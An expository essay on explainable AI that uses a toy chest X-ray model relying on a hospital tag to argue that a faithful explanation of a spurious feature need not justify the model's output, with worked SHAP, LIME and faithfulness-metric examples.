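# Faithful explanations of spurious features: why an accurate account of a model may not justify its output

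## What a post-hoc explanation reports, and what it leaves unsaid

Explainable artificial intelligence is a field of research that tries to make the outputs of machine-learning models understandable to people. Modern models can contain millions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can tell why a model produced a particular output by reading them. Researchers have therefore built methods that produce post-hoc explanations, which are accounts of a trained model's output given after training by a separate method or by the model itself. Such an explanation can describe the model accurately and still give no reason to accept the output. This happens when the model relies on a feature that correlated with the right answer only because of how people collected the data.

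### An X-ray model that relies on a hospital tag

Suppose a model scores chest X-rays for illness with the formula

score = 2T + L − 1.5

The model computes the score 2T + L − 1.5 and outputs "ill" if the score is above 0. T is 1 if the image carries a certain hospital's tag and 0 otherwise. L is lung opacity, the whiteness in the lungs that can indicate disease, on a scale from 0 to 1. T and L both average 0.5 over the training images, so the average score is 0. A patient whose image has the tag and whose lungs are fairly clear, with T = 1 and L = 0.2, gets a score of 2 + 0.2 − 1.5 = 0.7, so the model outputs "ill".

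*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), which introduced the widely used SHAP method, gives a rule for linear models whose features vary independently. Each feature contributes its weight times the difference between its value and its average. For this patient, the tag contributes 2 × (1 − 0.5) = +1.0 and opacity contributes 1 × (0.2 − 0.5) = −0.3. These sum to 0.7, the patient's score minus the average score. *Interprétabilité des modèles* (2020), a French review of explanation methods for insurers, shows that the contributions in a linear model always add up to this difference.

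The explanation is exact, but it contains no medical reason to call the patient ill. Opacity, the only medical evidence in the formula, counted against illness. It could not have changed the output, because a tagged image scores at least 0.5 even with clear lungs, and an untagged one scores at most −0.5 even with completely white lungs.

Ordinary training can produce a formula like this. A trained model is a formula whose numbers a computer has adjusted on many past examples until the outputs match the recorded answers, called labels. A feature is any property of the input that the formula can use. If most patients at the hospital that stamps its images were ill, the tag predicts the label well, and training gives it a large weight. Training has no step that separates medical features from other features.

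Labels can also differ from what users care about. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) labeled one hospital's X-rays with a program that searched the text of radiologists' reports and counted an X-ray as positive if the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. A model that predicts these labels well predicts what radiologists write, which is close to, but not the same as, whether the patient has pneumonia.

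### The main kinds of explanation

The numbers +1.0 and −0.3 are a feature attribution, an explanation that assigns each input feature a number for its contribution to the output. SHAP's numbers are Shapley values, an idea from game theory. The calculation starts from the average score, reveals the patient's features one at a time, and averages the change in score from each feature over every possible order. If the tag comes first, the score rises from 0 to 1.0 and then falls to 0.7. If opacity comes first, the score falls to −0.3 and then rises to 0.7. The order makes no difference here because the model's formula only adds the features' contributions. It does make a difference in models where features interact, which is why the changes are averaged.

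*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) proposed another attribution method, LIME, which generates inputs near the one being explained, collects the model's outputs for them and fits a simple model to the results. A linear fit to the tag model would recover its weights, 2 for the tag and 1 for opacity. The fit gives opacity a positive number because more opacity would raise the score, while SHAP gives it a negative number because this patient has less opacity than average. Both are correct, but a reader who does not know what each number measures can easily mistake one for the other.

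For images, the attribution is usually a heatmap that colours the pixels that contributed most. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays and found that the heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs but frequently highlighted laterality markers, the small symbols that identify the left or right side of the body. The positive and negative images came from different sources with different styles of marker. When DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image, the output changed significantly more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. On X-rays from other hospitals, the networks lost half their predictive performance.

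A bright spot on a map does not establish that the model's output depended on that part of the image. Some maps show attention, the weight that one component of a network gives to each patch of the image. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) found a component of a diagnostic model that concentrated on text stamped in the corner in 123 of 200 chest X-rays. When they switched it off, the diagnosis changed in 4.9% of those images and in 5.2% of the others. They conclude that other components carry the same information. That may be right, but we would also expect these results if the diagnoses never depended much on the text.

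Concept scores are coarser and measure how much the output depends on something people have a name for. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) applied one such method, visual concept ranking, to a model that takes images and text and was prompted to separate normal from abnormal chest X-rays. One of the top concepts was "wiring", meaning pacemaker wires and heart monitor leads, which are signs that a doctor already suspected illness.

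A counterfactual explanation gives a change to the input that would have changed the output. For the tagged patient, removing the tag lowers the score from 0.7 to −1.3. DeGrave and colleagues produced counterfactuals for real X-rays with a second network that redrew negative images to resemble positive ones. The network made the lungs whiter, as a radiologist would expect, but also added and removed markers.

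Explanations can also consist of training examples. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested a method that ranks the training images by their influence on an output (*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, 2022). For the tagged patient, the list would probably contain tagged images of ill people, and the reader would have to notice the tags without help.

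Finally, some explanations are written in words. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, describes systems that answer first and then generate a rationale from the input and the answer, as well as chain-of-thought systems, which write out intermediate steps before the answer. In radiology, *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026) compared written reports and a chatbot against heatmaps and boxes drawn around the suspected disease. Text is the easiest form to read, but a system can produce fluent text about lungs even when its diagnosis depended on a tag.

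### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reports what the model computes or relies on. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can easily have one without the other. For the tagged patient, "there is a hazy area at the base of the left lung" would be plausible but would misreport what the model relied on. A doctor would find the accurate explanation, "the tag contributed +1.0", absurd.

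Jacovi and Goldberg think that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, and give the example of a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending and believes that the explanation reflects the model's reasoning. They also use a hypothetical system to show that explanations can improve users' decisions without being faithful. Its heatmaps, none of which reflect the model's reasoning, highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users make better decisions because the nicer-looking maps accompany the correct outputs.

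Correct outputs do not prove faithfulness either. In *RFEval* (2026), researchers gave language models reasoning that contained a deliberate error. Models that followed the reasoning faithfully reached wrong answers, and once the analysis controlled for differences between models and tasks, accuracy had no detectable relation to faithfulness.

The tag model is unusual in having a completely faithful explanation. An explanation of a large network has to be simpler than the network, so it leaves something out, which is why Jacovi and Goldberg want to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. Researchers have not agreed on one way to measure it. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that each proposed measure is based on its own interpretation of what an explanation means.

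### Spurious features and justification

A spurious feature is one that correlates with the label in the training data for reasons that do not hold, or do not count, in the intended use. The usual statistical definition is narrower. The survey *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) defines a spurious correlation as one that is coincidental or that comes from an outside variable, which statisticians call a confounder. In the X-ray example, the confounder is the hospital, which determines both the tag and how ill the patients tend to be.

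The broader definition is closer to how researchers use the word. In *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) found that only 12 of 287 machine-learning papers relied on causal ideas to say what makes a correlation spurious, while in 126 the objection was that the correlation would not carry over to new data. A correlation without a direct causal link can also be useful for prediction. In Bell and Wang's example, the phase of the moon affects both moonlight and tides, so a bright night is a usable sign of a large tidal range even though moonlight does not cause the tides.

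If patients at the tagging hospital really are ill more often, the tag is statistical evidence of illness, but only while the mix of hospitals stays the same. Zech and colleagues pooled X-rays from two institutions, one with a pneumonia rate of 34.2% and the other with 1.2%. Ranking the images by institution alone scored 0.861 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. A network they trained on the pooled images scored 0.931 on new images from the same two institutions but 0.815 on images from a third. The tag model would do even worse if it were used only in the tagging hospital, where every image has T = 1 and the output would be "ill" for every patient. A doctor there would learn nothing about a particular patient's lungs from that output, because it depends only on the hospital, which she already knows.

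She lacks a justification, a reason to accept the output as correct or as an acceptable basis for a decision. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (Freiesleben and König, 2023) describes explanations as the actual reasons for a decision and justifications as good reasons for it. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) adds that a justification need not describe how anyone actually reached the decision.

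Making a faithful attribution more precise does not show whether the model's output is justified. The rule for the tag's contribution uses only a weight, a value and an average. If the names of the two columns were swapped, so that "opacity" got +1.0 and "tag" got −0.3, the calculation would not change. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, make this point about the COVID-19 networks. The heatmaps presented laterality markers and lung opacity in the same way, and distinguishing the two required knowing where the images came from and what radiologists examine.

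### Four combinations

Faithfulness and justification can therefore occur together, separately or not at all. The table gives an example of each.

| | Gives a reason to accept the output | Gives no such reason |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | A model uses lung opacity alone. The attribution names opacity, and the patient's opacity is high. | The tag model outputs "ill" for the patient with clear lungs. The attribution gives the tag +1.0. |
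| Unfaithful | The tag model outputs "ill" for a patient who does have pneumonia. A separate text generator describes the opacity visible in the image. | A heatmap method outlines the ribs on every X-ray, whatever the model computes. |

Some real methods produce explanations like the rib outlines. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) cites earlier work on methods whose output stays the same when someone replaces the model's weights with random numbers, so they explain nothing about the model. In the opacity example, the explanation gives only part of the reason to accept the output, because the reader also needs medical knowledge to see that high opacity matters.

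Faithful explanations of spurious features belong with the tagged patient in the upper right, but they can still be useful. An explanation is uninformative when it leaves a given reader no better able to answer a given question. The explanation "tag, +1.0" doesn't help a doctor decide whether her patient is ill, but an engineer who already knows that tags are not pathology can conclude from it that the model is unfit for use and stop it from reaching a clinic.

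Whether an explanation exposes a spurious feature depends largely on what the engineer already knows. Adebayo and colleagues trained networks to rely on artificial signals, including a hospital tag on X-rays of hands. They found that attributions and concept scores could reveal a visible signal when the person checking knew what to look for, but no method was reliable for signals the person did not know about. Even when participants in their human experiment had been warned about the possible signals, only concept scores showed evidence of helping them.

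## Decide which question the explanation must answer

A doctor who asks why the tag model output "ill" for her patient may want to know how the model reached the output, why she should believe it, whether its basis is acceptable, or what would change it. An explanation can answer one of these questions without answering the others, so she should decide which one matters before she judges the explanation.

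| Question | Evidence that would answer it | What a faithful report contributes |
|---|---|---|
| How did the system reach the output? | An accurate account of what the model computed or relied on | The answer. For the tagged patient, the tag contributed +1.0 and opacity −0.3. |
| Why should anyone believe the output? | Signs of illness in the patient, or a record of correct outputs for similar patients | A hint about what to check. The report does not show that the patient is ill. |
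| Is the basis acceptable? | What the model relied on, and a medical, ethical or legal standard to hold it against | The basis, but not the standard |
| What would change the output? | The model's outputs for altered inputs | The answer, if the report covers altered inputs. Without the tag, the output would be "not ill". |

Knowing what would change an output is different from knowing whether the output is justified. Removing the tag would change the model's output even though the patient's lungs would be the same. Counterfactuals are more useful to people who can act on them. Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, gives the example of an applicant for a residence permit who learns that she needs more money in the bank. She now knows what to do, but not the full reasons for the refusal or whether the procedure is reliable. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in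 AI*, add that a counterfactual describes a single alternative case. If that case is irrelevant to what the reader cares about, she cannot use it to judge whether the decision was justifiable.

### Expert systems and the missing reasons

Researchers ran into this problem long before modern machine learning. In the 1970s they began to build expert systems, programs that apply rules written with the help of human experts. One of them, MYCIN, prompted doctors for information about a patient with an infection and recommended antibiotics. The doctor could respond to a question by typing WHY. Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 paper, reproduces a session in which MYCIN prompts the user to say whether the patient is a "compromised host", someone with weakened defences against infection. The user types WHY three times, and each time MYCIN prints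 a rule. The first rule connects the question to whether the patient is immunosuppressed, the second connects immunosuppression to steroid use, and the third connects steroid use to the bacteria that may be causing the patient's meningitis.

These reports were faithful, because MYCIN worked by applying those rules. But it could not explain why a rule was sound. One rule was not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to a patient under 8. If a doctor asked why MYCIN had ruled out the drug for a 6-year-old, the program could report the rule and the patient's age, but not why age mattered.

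Clancey supplies the missing steps. Tetracycline settles in a child's developing bones and discolours the permanent teeth. This is an undesirable change to the body, so doctors should avoid the drug. MYCIN could give the right advice about a six-year-old without any of this. But if tetracycline were the only drug likely to save the child's life, a doctor who knew the reason for the rule could see that saving the child mattered more than avoiding stained teeth. The reasoning also includes a value judgement, that stained teeth are bad, which is so widely shared that nobody thinks to ask for a defence of it.

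Clancey found that some rules can be explained just by pointing out that they rest on definitions or common knowledge, such as that a male patient is not pregnant. Rules that rest on causes take the most work to explain, and he includes among them some "empirical associations", which are correlations that nobody understands.

Clancey used "explain" and "justify" as synonyms, but Swartout (1983) separated them in *XPLAIN*. He worked on a program that advised doctors on doses of digitalis, a heart drug whose poisonous dose is not much larger than its useful one. In informal trials in 1979, medical students and fellows asked both how the program calculated its figures and why its advice was reasonable. The program could describe its calculations but not justify them. For a patient with high blood calcium, it reported that it had set a "factor of reduction" to 0.75, but it had no record of the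 medical reason. Calcium and digitalis both make other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker, which can set off a dangerous rhythm. Swartout compares such programs to a person who bakes a cake from a recipe without knowing why it contains baking powder.

His solution, XPLAIN, was a program that wrote the digitalis program. It started from a set of causal facts about the heart and a set of general principles, such as giving less of a drug when something else in the patient adds to its dangerous effects. It recorded how it combined the facts and principles, so it could later print the causal reason for lowering the dose. The justification depended on the accuracy of the facts people had entered. If someone had entered a false causal link, XPLAIN would have printed it as a reason too.

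The tag model's output is harder to justify than MYCIN's. The tetracycline rule had a good reason behind it, which was missing from the program, but a programmer could have asked a doctor for it. Nobody ever had a medical reason for giving the tag a weight of 2, so even a complete record of the training would not contain one.

Clancey later became more cautious about what such records can prove. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), he wrote that he had originally thought of a rule's justification as objective documentation of why the rule was correct. He now preferred to call it a design rationale, an account of why people built the program as they did. He thought people could find any number of rationales for or against the same rule as circumstances changed.

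Few researchers in explainable AI define justification. Mittelstadt and colleagues name Biran and McKeown (2014) as an exception. In their definitions, an explanation answers the question "how did the system arrive at the prediction?" and a justification answers "why should we believe the prediction is correct?" This definition of justification doesn't address whether the basis for the prediction is acceptable. A lender could predict accurately who will repay a loan and still be wrong to use the applicants' race to do it. *The Case Against Explainability* (Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach, 2023) describes a broader legal sense of the word, in which a justification also has to show that the decision was right and just.

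### Where intuition works and where it fails

The central claim of *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) is that people who read a description of a model usually judge the model by intuition, often without noticing. Selbst and Barocas argue that critics of machine learning have treated two different complaints as one. A model is inscrutable if its rules are too numerous, complex and interdependent for a person to follow, in which case people need a usable description of them. A model is nonintuitive if a person can see which statistical relationships it uses but cannot make sense of why they hold. A better description will not help then, because people need to know why the rules are what they are.

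The tag model is not inscrutable. According to Selbst and Barocas, a model is easy to follow when its output changes steadily with each input, always moves in the same direction, never jumps, and depends on few variables. The tag model's score fits this description about as well as any formula could, and anyone can work it out by hand. Describing the model more clearly would not fix its fault.

Selbst and Barocas find three motives behind the demand for explanations. Some people believe that respect for a person's dignity requires an explanation. Others want to help people get a better result next time. A third group wants to reveal the basis of a decision so that people can debate whether it is justified. Selbst and Barocas criticize this third group because its members tend to assume that people who can see the basis will also be able to judge its merits.

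People can sometimes recognise a spurious feature and use what they know about it to explain how the mistake arose. Caruana and colleagues found that a model had learned to associate asthma with a lower risk of death from pneumonia. Anyone who knows a little about asthma can tell that something is wrong. The association arose because asthmatic patients had received faster and more focused care. Ribeiro and colleagues described a model that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, which people could also recognise as a mistake and explain. Similarly, a doctor can recognise the hospital tag, knows that it is not a symptom, and can guess that the hospital treats sicker patients.

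The story does not have to be true to be convincing. While writing, Selbst and Barocas disagreed about whether the wolves or the huskies were in the snow, and had to look it up. They concluded that the story would have been just as compelling the other way round. Clancey gives the example of medical students who learned that bacteria eat glucose, which helped them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Biologists have since discredited that story, but the sign is still useful.

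Intuition is least helpful when a pattern is merely strange. Selbst and Barocas ask what an expert should think if the pneumonia model had relied on skin cancer instead of asthma. She would be unable to make sense of the pattern, but it would be a mistake to dismiss it as an accident of the data. They call such patterns nonintuitive rather than counterintuitive because people have no expectations for them to contradict. Such patterns will be common, since much of the value of machine learning lies in finding patterns that people would not have thought of.

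Suppose the feature with the weight of 2 in the X-ray example were an unusually thin collarbone instead of a tag. A thin collarbone might be a sign of age or poor nutrition, and so of a real risk of pneumonia. Or it might be an effect of the X-ray machine at one hospital. The attribution would be +1.0 and perfectly faithful either way, and the doctor could not tell by intuition which was true.

Anyone who relies on intuition therefore needs a default rule for strange patterns, and Selbst and Barocas find two opposite ones in use. In the technical examples, researchers remove patterns that are obviously wrong and keep the rest. Some legal scholars would do the reverse. Pauline Kim, for example, discusses a finding that employees who had installed their own web browser stayed longer in their jobs. She would make it illegal to use such a pattern if nobody can explain it and its use disadvantages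 a protected group. The technical default would keep the collarbone even if it were an effect of the machine, while a real sign of disease could be discarded under the legal one. Selbst and Barocas do not think restricting models to causes would solve the problem, because causes can be as complicated and surprising as correlations.

Selbst and Barocas propose instead that developers document how they built the model, including the options they rejected and why. In their example, a lender's model uses social media data, and Black applicants sue because it refuses them credit at a higher rate. If the court asks only for an intuitive link between social media and repayment, the lender's engineer can answer only that the data show a statistical one. With documentation, she might be able to show that her team tested the model with and without the social media data and that including the data reduced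 the racial disparity. That would be a reason to use a feature that nobody can explain, and no feature attribution could have provided it. The court would still have to decide whether the reason is good enough. Selbst and Barocas admit that even full documentation will not be enough to evaluate some models, but they expect there to be far fewer of them.

### Whether accuracy is enough

Some philosophers think a person can be justified in believing a model's output without any explanation. Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, and Juan Durán has applied it to computer models under the name computational reliabilism. Medicine has good precedents for this. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, point out that people have trusted paracetamol for decades although researchers still do not fully understand how it relieves pain.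 In their view, trust in drugs comes from clinical trials and the institutions that oversee them.

The tag model could have an impressive record too. Suppose a hospital group tests it on these 100 X-rays:

| X-rays | Patients who are ill | Patients who are not ill |
|---|---|---|
| Tag, white lungs | 44 | 0 |
| Tag, clear lungs | 1 | 5 |
| No tag, white lungs | 5 | 1 |
| No tag, clear lungs | 0 | 44 |

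The model outputs "ill" for the 50 tagged images and "not ill" for the other 50. It is right about 45 in each group, so its accuracy is 90%. But the patient in the running example has a tag and clear lungs, and the model is right about only one of the six patients like that. A doctor who believed the model's output because of its 90% accuracy would probably be wrong.

A reliabilist can reasonably reply that the record that matters is the one for patients like this one, and one in six is a terrible record. But it is hard to know which patients to count separately. There are countless ways to divide up 100 X-rays, and the overall figure doesn't indicate that they should be divided by the tag. A faithful explanation does, and this may be its best use for someone who cares only about accuracy. The record also depends on the labels, which may show only what radiologists wrote.

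Accuracy also does not settle whether the basis of an output is acceptable. Babic and colleagues accept this, and say people can trust a model they do not understand if it is both reliable and justifiable. They argue that explanation is neither necessary nor sufficient for the ethical use of a system. To show that it is not sufficient, they imagine a simple, transparent algorithm that ranks patients for organ transplants by legitimate criteria but lowers the chances of anyone who drives a red sports car. A person who learned this would fully understand the algorithm but trust it less. A doctor who learned that a model relied on the hospital tag would likewise trust that model less.

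Much of their case against post-hoc explanations is that methods such as LIME and SHAP only approximate the model and so give people a rationalization. But even the tag model's attribution, which is exact, is not enough to justify the model's output.

The claim that explanation is unnecessary is harder to accept. A hospital could reject the tag model after a failed trial without ever finding out about the tag. Babic and colleagues also allow people to justify a system by how it distributes benefits and harms. This makes sense for a transplant queue, where a fair distribution is a large part of what people want. But a doctor making a diagnosis wants to know whether this patient is ill, and she can't learn that from a fair distribution of errors. If she also wants to know whether the basis of the output is acceptable, someone has to find out what the basis is.

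### Whether machines can give reasons as people do

People's explanations of their own decisions are far from complete, but others routinely use them to judge those decisions. We might say that a judge gave a lenient sentence because she believed the offender was remorseful and wanted to rehabilitate him, without describing what her neurons were doing. In *Explaining machine learning decisions*, Zerilli argues that an explanation of roughly this form, with something like beliefs and goals, is often enough to assess whether an automated decision is justified, provided it lets people track what the system does. He takes the idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who observed that the easiest way to predict a chess computer is to treat it as a player who knows the rules and wants to win.

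An explanation of this kind for the tag model would be that it "believes" patients with tagged images are ill. This explanation matches the model's output for every X-ray, and a doctor who reads it can see at once that the output is unjustified. Zerilli's standard works well here because it lets the doctor assess the decision, even though the assessment is negative.

The standard is less safe when an explanation matches the model's output in most cases but not all. Suppose someone tells the doctor that the model "believes" patients with white lungs are ill. In the table above, this matches the output for 88 of the 100 X-rays, and she would have no medical objection to it. It fails for the 12 in which the tag and the lungs indicate different diagnoses, and her patient is one of those. Anyone who uses Zerilli's standard would need to test the explanation on such cases before relying on it.

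Babic and colleagues also start from human reasons but reach a different conclusion. They distinguish motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. An appeals court reviews the reasons a trial judge gave in her opinion and does not usually try to discover what moved her. Babic and colleagues think that automated decisions need normative reasons too, and that people must supply them through moral reasoning. The comparison has a limit. A doctor who examines another tagged patient and finds clear signs of pneumonia has a good reason to accept the output "ill", but she has justified her own diagnosis and has no more reason than before to rely on the model.

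The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that a good explanation includes the reasons for a decision and why those reasons are the right criteria, according to Stanford Rewired's *Here's How to Build Trust in Algorithms*. The magazine's example is Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin judge sentenced to six years in prison after consulting an algorithm that rated him likely to reoffend. A description of how the algorithm reached its rating might mention his criminal record. Vredenburgh would also require the claim that a criminal record is a suitable indicator of reoffending, and Loomis could then dispute that claim.

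Under Vredenburgh's requirement, the hospital using the X-ray model would have to state that a tag is a suitable indicator of illness. Few doctors would endorse that claim, so the requirement would probably expose the fault. But a statistician might endorse it, because 45 of the 50 tagged patients in the table are ill. The claim is true of the 100 X-rays in the table but useless in a hospital that tags every image. An institution could meet the requirement by asserting such a claim confidently, so the claim needs evidence about where and for whom it holds.

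Pamuk, who writes about governments, thinks justifying decisions one at a time misses the choices officials made when they designed and adopted the system. She wants those responsible to justify the whole system to the public, including how it distributes benefits and burdens, by standards people have set through politics. In a public hospital, this would mean asking the managers why they bought the tag model and which patients they use it on. One patient's feature attribution would not answer those questions.

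## Test whether the explanation is faithful, and know what a pass means

A doctor can learn how a model reached its output only from a faithful explanation. Anyone who can run the model on altered inputs can test whether an explanation is faithful. But two tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, and an explanation that passes a sound test can still mislead its reader.

### How to run a test

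Most tests have four steps:

1. Turn the explanation into a prediction about the model. For the tagged patient, "the tag contributed +1.0" becomes "with the tag at its average value, the score would be 1.0 lower".
2. Choose altered inputs that could prove the prediction wrong.
3. Run the model on them.
4. Compare the scores with the prediction, and combine the results into one number if there are several.

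The simplest version is a removal test, which replaces a feature with a neutral value such as its average. The tagged patient has a score of 0.7. Replacing the tag with its average of 0.5 gives 2 × 0.5 + 0.2 − 1.5 = −0.3, a fall of 1.0. Restoring the tag and replacing opacity with its average gives 2 + 0.5 − 1.5 = 1.0, a rise of 0.3. The attribution gave +1.0 to the tag and −0.3 to opacity, which matches both changes. It therefore passes the test, but the doctor still has no reason to think that her patient is ill.

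No real image has half a tag, but this does not matter in the tag model, because its score for half a tag is the average of its scores for a tagged and an untagged image. A neural network's score, however, may change because the altered image looks like nothing in its training data, and a tester could mistake this for the effect of the missing feature. The "remove and retrain" method avoids this problem by deleting the feature from all the images and training a new model. But the result describes the new model, which may rely on something else.

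*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, by Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, puts eight published tests into a common notation. In the formulas below, s(x) is the model's score for input x, and a higher score means stronger support for the output.

Infidelity is for explanations that give every feature a number:

infidelity = average of (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

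Here φ is the list of attributions, and I is the list of amounts that the tester subtracts from the features. To get φ·I, she multiplies each attribution by the amount subtracted from its feature and adds the results. The sum is the fall in the score that the attributions predict, and the part in square brackets is the actual fall. An infidelity of 0 is perfect.

The other two formulas are for explanations that pick out a set of features, R, without giving them numbers. A tester can turn an attribution into such a set by taking the features with the highest numbers.

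sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R kept)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with R removed)

The name "sufficiency" is confusing because a low value is the good result. It means the chosen features are enough to keep the score up. High comprehensiveness means the score falls without them. DeYoung and colleagues proposed both measures for text, where the tester deletes words and the score is the probability of the predicted class. The same formulas work for the tag model if the tester uses the model's ordinary score and replaces features with their averages.

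| Feature named | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Tag | 0.7 − 1.0 = −0.3 | 0.7 − (−0.3) = 1.0 |
| Lung opacity | 0.7 − (−0.3) = 1.0 | 0.7 − 1.0 = −0.3 |

The tag scores better on both tests. Contributions in the tag model are additive, so sufficiency and comprehensiveness sum to 0.7 for any set of features R. A change to R that improves one score therefore also improves the other.

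Some attributions look wrong even before a removal test. In *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to classify shapes and only afterwards added a bright pixel to the corner of the test images from one class. The model could not have learned to use the pixel, but several common methods attributed the output to it. This suggests that the attributions are wrong but doesn't prove it, since a network's output can change in response to something absent from its training data. Removing the pixel from an image and running the model again would show whether the pixel affected the output for that image.

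### Why tests disagree

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can give conflicting results when features interact. Suppose a hospital prints its tag in both top corners, and a model outputs 1 if it finds either tag and 0 otherwise. An explanation that names only the left tag has perfect sufficiency, because that tag alone keeps the output at 1. But its comprehensiveness is 0, because removing the left tag doesn't change the output.

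Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can all contradict one another. Their example is a model with four features that scores 20 when all four are present. Removing the features one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The table compares three attributions for this model, with the two highest-ranked features in each as the set R.

| Attribution | Two highest features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
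|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution does best on a different test. The numbers 12, 3, 2 and 1 are the exact effects of removing each feature alone, so their infidelity is 0. But with only features 1 and 2 present, the model's score is just 1. Features 2 and 3 alone keep the score at 7, so the attribution that favors them has the best sufficiency. Removing features 3 and 4 leaves only features 1 and 2, so the score falls by 19, and the attribution that favors 3 and 4 has the best comprehensiveness.

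All eight tests fit one general formula:

faithfulness = A[ℓ(ω)], with ω drawn from ν

Each ω is a comparison between the original input and an altered one, and ν determines which comparisons the tester makes. The rule ℓ scores the model's response in each comparison, and A combines the scores. The tester therefore has to decide what the explanation claims, which comparisons bear on that claim and how to combine the results.

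The choice of claim matters even for the tag model. SHAP's numbers for the patient are 1.0 and −0.3, while a LIME fit recovers the weights, 2 and 1. Suppose a tester sets one feature at a time to its average. If she treats each change as a switch, with I = 1, SHAP's numbers predict the changes in the score exactly, and the weights do not. If she instead measures I in the feature's own units, setting the tag to its average is a change of 0.5, so the weight correctly predicts a fall of 2 × 0.5 = 1.0, while SHAP's number predicts only 0.5.

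| Attribution | Infidelity with on/off changes | Infidelity in the features' own units |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP's numbers (1.0, −0.3) | 0 | 0.2 |
| Weights (2, 1) | 1.3 | 0 |

Neither explanation is wrong about the model. The ranking flips because the tester reads the numbers as a different kind of prediction.

Tests also differ in what they compare. Some remove the highest-ranked features in order and measure how quickly the score drops. Others add noise to the features the explanation left out, which should make little difference if the explanation is right. The outcome also depends on how a test combines its results. Faithfulness correlation measures whether larger attributions go with larger changes in the score. Multiplying both of SHAP's attributions by ten would leave this correlation the same but raise the infidelity with on/off changes from 0 to about 44.

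Shanklin and colleagues think that these tests share a standard, that an explanation should match how the model behaves, but that this standard leaves open what the explanation says. They therefore don't regard most of the tests as just poor measurements of a single quantity. People can read an attribution as a forecast of changes in the score, as a ranking, or as a shortlist of features. The right test depends on which reading the user needs, and they work this out for the notices that American lenders send to rejected applicants. For the X-ray model, an engineer can use comprehensiveness to check whether cropping out the tag would change the output. Sufficiency is the better test of whether a tag could produce the output "ill" on its own.

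This is a sensible view, but it lets a developer choose the claim after seeing the results. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) mentions the concern that developers can make their own method look especially faithful by picking a favourable metric. The best protection is to write down the claim, the comparisons and the way of combining results before running the model. A reader given only a faithfulness score should ask for all three.

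### Shapley values can describe the model or the data

Explanation methods disagree with each other as much as the tests do. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six attribution methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same output was below 0.5 (1 means identical rankings). They argue that every attribution method rests on assumptions, and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them.

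The most important assumption behind Shapley values is how to fill in features that the calculation has not yet revealed, since the model needs some value for them. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares two ways of doing this. Interventional Shapley values ignore any connection between the features, so even if the calculation has revealed white lungs, it fills in the tag from the whole set of patients. Observational Shapley values take the connection into account by filling in the tag only from patients who also have white lungs.

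For a linear model, the interventional value of a feature is

β(x − μ)

This is the rule that gave the tag +1.0, where β is the weight, x is the value and μ is the average. It holds for interventional values even when the features are correlated. Observational values match the interventional ones if the features are independent, but can differ greatly if they are not.

The 100 X-rays from the hospital group's test illustrate the difference. Fifty of the patients had white lungs, and 44 of those 50 also had a tag. Suppose a simpler model ignores the lungs and uses the formula 2T − 1, so it scores 1 with a tag and −1 without one. Its average score is 0. A patient with a tag and white lungs gets a score of 1.

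The interventional values are +1.0 for the tag and 0 for the lungs. The observational values are averages over the two orders in which the features can be revealed. If the tag is revealed first, the score goes from 0 to 1, and the lungs add nothing. If the lungs are revealed first, the score goes from 0 to 0.76, the average score of patients with white lungs, and the tag adds the remaining 0.24. The averages are +0.62 for the tag and +0.38 for the lungs. A doctor who saw these averages might think the model had found some medical evidence, when it had never used the lungs.

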